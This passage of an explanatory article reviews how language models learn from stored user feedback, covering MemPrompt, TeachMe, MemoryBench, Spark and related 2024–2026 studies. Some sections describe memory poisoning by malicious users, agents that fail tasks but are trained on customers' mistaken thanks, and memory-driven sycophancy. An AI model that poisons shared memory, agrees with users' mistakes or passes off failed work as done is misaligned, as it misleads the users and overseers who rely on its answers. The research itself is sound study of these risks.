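In the simulated tests, the program supplied a key fact from the dataset whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. The researchers then measured accuracy on new questions, many of which depended on the same facts. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA, a set of science questions, and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another. These results were within about one point of the accuracy TeachMe reached when given the key facts for every training question. However, the same model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it answered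 directly, without writing an argument, so TeachMe with feedback beat that simpler method by only 1.8 points on each test.

On the 500 OBQA test questions, feedback turned 74 wrong answers into right ones, but the net gain was only 22, so about 52 answers must have gone from right to wrong. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of the improvements and found that about a quarter rested on incoherent arguments that happened to support the right answer.

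They also examined 50 cases in which feedback did not help. In 54% of them, the necessary fact was in the memory but the search missed it. For example, TeachMe failed to retrieve "A mammal is warm-blooded" when asked whether a toad, snake, turtle or skunk is warm-blooded. The question does not contain the word "mammal", which is the same difficulty that led to GUD-IR. Another 24% of the failures came from facts missing from the memory, and the rest from poor arguments or poor scoring.

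For the test with real users, the researchers chose 31 OBQA questions that were difficult for TeachMe, all based on five facts. Eight people from their organisation each corrected TeachMe on five of the questions, one for each fact. They averaged 19 minutes each and 2.7 corrections or other actions per question. Accuracy on the other 26 questions then rose from 38% to 55%.

People can therefore teach such a system something that carries over to related questions, although the sample was small, with eight colleagues and 26 hand-picked questions. TeachMe's users were also acting as teachers and asked questions they knew the answers to. Their success doesn't show that people can correct a model when they don't know the answer, which MemPrompt is meant to let them do.

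Across the eight sessions, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In one of the seven, TeachMe had correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe in water. After the teaching session, it retrieved the irrelevant fact that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns and changed its answer to penguins.

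## What the approach offers for aligning a model with its users

Developers do most of the work of aligning a language model (getting it to behave as people intend) before they release it. Interactive alignment continues this work after release, through exchanges with users. MemPrompt is an early example, although Madaan and colleagues presented it more narrowly, as a cheap way to make GPT-3 more useful and a step towards "personalized, correctable models". They did not test whether feedback made GPT-3 more honest or less harmful.

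Tandon and his colleagues saw the memory as a stopgap between rounds of retraining, which might be a week or several months apart, and did not expect it to replace training. It would keep the model from repeating mistakes in the meantime, and developers could use the collected comments to train the next version.

Tandon made the connection to alignment explicit in *Let Me Teach You* (2024), an opinion paper with Beatriz Borges and other colleagues. They describe comments in ordinary language as an increasingly popular way to align models with human preferences, but object that researchers usually design this feedback by hand and not very systematically. They base their framework, FELT, on ideas from teaching because educators have studied feedback for much longer. FELT sets out how feedback can vary and classifies what a comment can contain.

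Tandon's systems cover much of this range. In MERCURIE, the comments only point to a fault, while in MemPrompt's variant for factual questions, the comment gives the right answer.

### Corrections that people can read

MemPrompt lets people without expert knowledge correct a model, and each correction is available starting with the next similar question. People can also read, edit and delete these corrections.

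*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) takes readability further by having the model keep notes in ordinary text files. When the model receives feedback, it turns it into a general rule and adds the rule to a new or existing file. For example, a complaint that one paragraph lacked synesthetic language (language that mixes the senses) becomes a rule for later writing. Before a new task, the model reads the file names and opens the files that seem relevant. A person can inspect and correct the same files.

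On the final tasks of each type in a sequence of 12 mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with feedback and memory and 0.52 with neither. Another Claude model wrote the feedback from a private scoring guide and also graded the answers. The test therefore shows that a model can learn one judge's preferences, which may not be what a wider group of users wants. Gallego's full set of tasks includes moral dilemmas in which some guides reward weighing consequences and others reward strict duty, and the method can teach either, depending on who gives the feedback.

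Commercial assistants have adopted similar memories. In February 2024 OpenAI began testing one for ChatGPT that let users tell it what to remember, see what it had stored and delete individual entries. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe how IBM's agents store short written guidelines in a library that reviewers can access through a web interface. They also describe "dreaming", Anthropic's process for tidying its managed agents' memory, which removes outdated entries and keeps the more recent of any two that contradict each other.

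### Does stored feedback help with later tasks?

MemPrompt's questions about words mostly repeated earlier phrasings. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which feedback on one group of tasks had to help with different ones. Its 11 datasets, in English and Chinese, included legal work, academic work, creative writing and questions about long conversations.

A simulated user, usually a language model with access to a reference answer or scoring guide, commented on the system's answers to the training tasks. The system stored these conversations and then attempted the test tasks. Ai and colleagues compared three specialised memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) with a plain search that retrieved the stored conversations closest in meaning to each test task. All used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The scores below are out of 100, after rescaling within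 each dataset.

| System | Open domain | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.2 | 71.5 | 46.4 |
| Plain search | 65.8 | 71.9 | 48.1 |
| A-Mem | 62.4 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Mem0 | – | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| MemoryOS | 58.9 | 62.1 | 42.9 |

Plain search scored less than two points higher than no memory in each area. The specialised systems scored lower than no memory in seven of their eight results, and Mem0 was too slow to finish the open-domain tasks. Plain search helped a little more with the larger Qwen3-32B, raising the open-domain score from 67.8 to 69.6 and the legal score from 46.3 to 49.2.

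The feedback itself was useful, since the model's score rose on most datasets when it saw the feedback on its answer and tried the same question again. The systems had difficulty applying the feedback to other questions. Ai and colleagues think the specialised systems treat feedback as facts to recall, when it is information about how to do a task. They also found that some systems did worse with a memory of feedback than without one, even on questions that had already received feedback. They blame irrelevant entries in the prompt, which had also hurt FBNet.

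Real users might give less helpful comments than these simulated ones, because an ordinary user would not have the reference answer. In a check on 200 tasks, human judges found the simulated comments more plausible than hired annotators' comments 59% of the time, which suggests that the simulated comments sound natural.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, report much larger gains. They work for The Memory Company and tested its own product, Spark. In their experiment, an AI agent serves simulated bank customers and has to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents. A task succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. After a failure, the agent receives the correct sequence of actions and writes a rule for the memory about what to do in that situation.

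The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 39.7% of its attempts, compared with 24.8% without memory. It solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. The simulated customers varied their wording between attempts, so the agent had to recognise the situation each time.

These gains came from repeating the same tasks. In the first round, the agent did about as well as the one without memory, which solved 22 tasks, even though by the later tasks its memory held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule. Their results support using corrections for problems that recur, but provide little evidence that a correction helps with a new kind of problem.

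The corrections were also complete and free of errors. A bank employee reviewing a case might be able to provide such a correction, but a customer usually couldn't. Tablan and colleagues tested a weaker signal on another model, Mistral Large, by telling it only whether it had succeeded. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 10.3%, compared with 17.0% when it received full corrections.

Stored corrections may also have the advantage of outlasting the model that produced them. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it used the memory built by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's memory. Both tests used the same 97 tasks, so they share the limitation above. Still, they suggest that users might not have to start again when a company replaces its model.

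### How much to remember

A growing memory raises the question of how many entries to show the model at once. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM found that the best number depends on the model. They tested agents on 168 tasks in simulated applications such as email and payments. The memory entries were lessons from the agent's own earlier runs, which an automatic evaluator had marked as successes or failures, so the study is more relevant to the size of a memory than to the quality of users' comments.

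DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of the tasks without memory, 82.7% with a summary of 12 rules, and 89.3% with all 191 of its guidelines in the prompt. The summary left out most of the 144 guidelines that each came from a single lesson, and these turned out to be valuable. A user's unusual comment may likewise be worth keeping even if nobody else makes it.

The weaker gpt-oss-120b started at 39.9% and reached 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, but 55.4% with a selection of about 29. The difference between the last two scores is seven tasks, and the researchers treat anything under about five as noise. Too much memory can make the agent do worse without reporting an error, so the problem can go unnoticed. IBM's system therefore selects guidelines by default and lets developers change the number.

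A lesson that many runs support can still be wrong. One popular guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the application returned 5 items by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and missed the rest. The researchers corrected the guideline by hand, and the agent completed the task again.

The guideline was easy to repair because it was a readable sentence, but someone had to investigate the failure first. Jayaram and colleagues now think the most important thing their system lacks is a check for incorrect or outdated entries, and they would not run a memory unattended without one. The same caution applies to user feedback, because many users who share a misconception would also submit matching comments.

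### When users thank a model for a failure

User feedback is limited by how well the user can judge the result. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested small models that learned from customers' reactions. During the day, an agent served simulated airline and shop customers, and a separate model read how each conversation ended to decide whether the customer was satisfied. At night, the system trained the agent on the conversations in which the customer was judged satisfied. Unlike MemPrompt, the system changed the weights of an adapter, a small trainable addition to the model, and kept no memory of feedback.

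Only 20% of the accepted conversations had succeeded. In the other 80%, the agent had failed, but customers thanked it because they could not see the database that recorded the outcome. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect, and the conversation became a lesson.

After 30 days, the larger model's score on a set of test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training only on real successes also lowered the score, to 13%, so the false lessons may explain only part of the decline. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the model scored 35% after learning from real successes and 2% after learning from customers' reactions.

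MemPrompt would fail differently because it stores a comment only when a user objects. If a user thanks it for a wrong answer, it stores nothing, and the model can repeat the mistake.

Kongsilp recommends trusting a reaction only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and using verified outcomes wherever they exist. Ignoring unclear reactions had mixed success in a shopping test where the simulated users knew the outcome. When users politely complained or gave up, an earlier version of the system misread 15.8% of those reactions as approval. A new version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, which cut the error rate to 1.0%.

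For two weeks, four of five agents using the new version stayed close to the results of learning from true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, and the agents learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60 they had lost most or all of their gains, for reasons that are still unknown.

### Whose feedback should count

Madaan and colleagues tested MemPrompt with one simulated user at a time. A memory shared by several users could contain contradictory comments. If one person uses "similar to" for meaning and another uses it for sound, a comment that helps the first will mislead the second. The researchers suggest grouping users whose feedback applies to one another and adding a component that would combine related comments into one suited to the new case, but they built neither. A separate memory for each person would avoid the conflict, but users would have to repeat corrections that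 others had already made.

Disagreement is harder to settle when the feedback concerns morality. MemPrompt's simulated user took its moral feedback from crowdworkers' labels. In one example, GPT-3 treated running a blender at 3 a.m. as a question about authority, and the feedback was that it is about harm. In another, GPT-3 judged teaching a child a musical instrument to be "good" and was marked wrong because the label was "okay". A higher score means closer agreement with these labels, which other people could reasonably dispute.

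Madaan and colleagues recognised that people with different beliefs, gender identities and cultural backgrounds might give conflicting feedback. They called for checks to keep the resulting output from causing harm. Someone would still have to decide which comments to accept, and that person's values would also influence the model.

MemPrompt assumes that nobody gives hostile feedback, but Tandon and his colleagues warned that a malicious user could take control of a system that relied on it, such as a home robot. Anyone who can add bad entries to a shared memory may be able to change how the model responds to other users. The researchers hoped that better retrieval with GUD-IR and combining several comments would reduce the influence of a bad entry, but they did not test either against an attacker.

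Spark, the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, has separate filters to reject malicious entries and entries of little value. It also ranks entries partly by whether agents found them useful before. The experiment supplied only correct feedback, so it did not show how well these protections work when feedback is wrong or hostile.

Even honest comments can reveal personal information. Madaan and colleagues give the example of a user who explains that an "interesting" film means one with romance in it. That preference is harmless, but a comment about an illness or a family dispute could be stored the same way, and a system with shared memory might retrieve it for a stranger. They say that a system must keep its memory from leaking such information, but they don't specify how. One option is to keep everything on the user's own device, which is part of the reason Kongsilp studied models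 small enough to run there. This protects privacy but prevents users from sharing corrections.

A private memory can still make a model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Shomik Jain and colleagues gave models information from two weeks of conversations with 38 people. The models tended to agree more with this information, although the effect varied between models. Memory profiles summarising the user were associated with the largest increases.

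MemPrompt's original design offers some protection against a model agreeing with its users' mistakes, because the user comments it stores explain what a question means and leave the answer to the model. A designer could extend this by storing users' opinions separately from explanations of their wording and leaving the opinions out of the prompt when a question is factual. The two would sometimes be hard to tell apart, because a user who says an answer is wrong may be correcting the model's mistake or asking it to accept the user's own, and the memory would store both comments in the same form.
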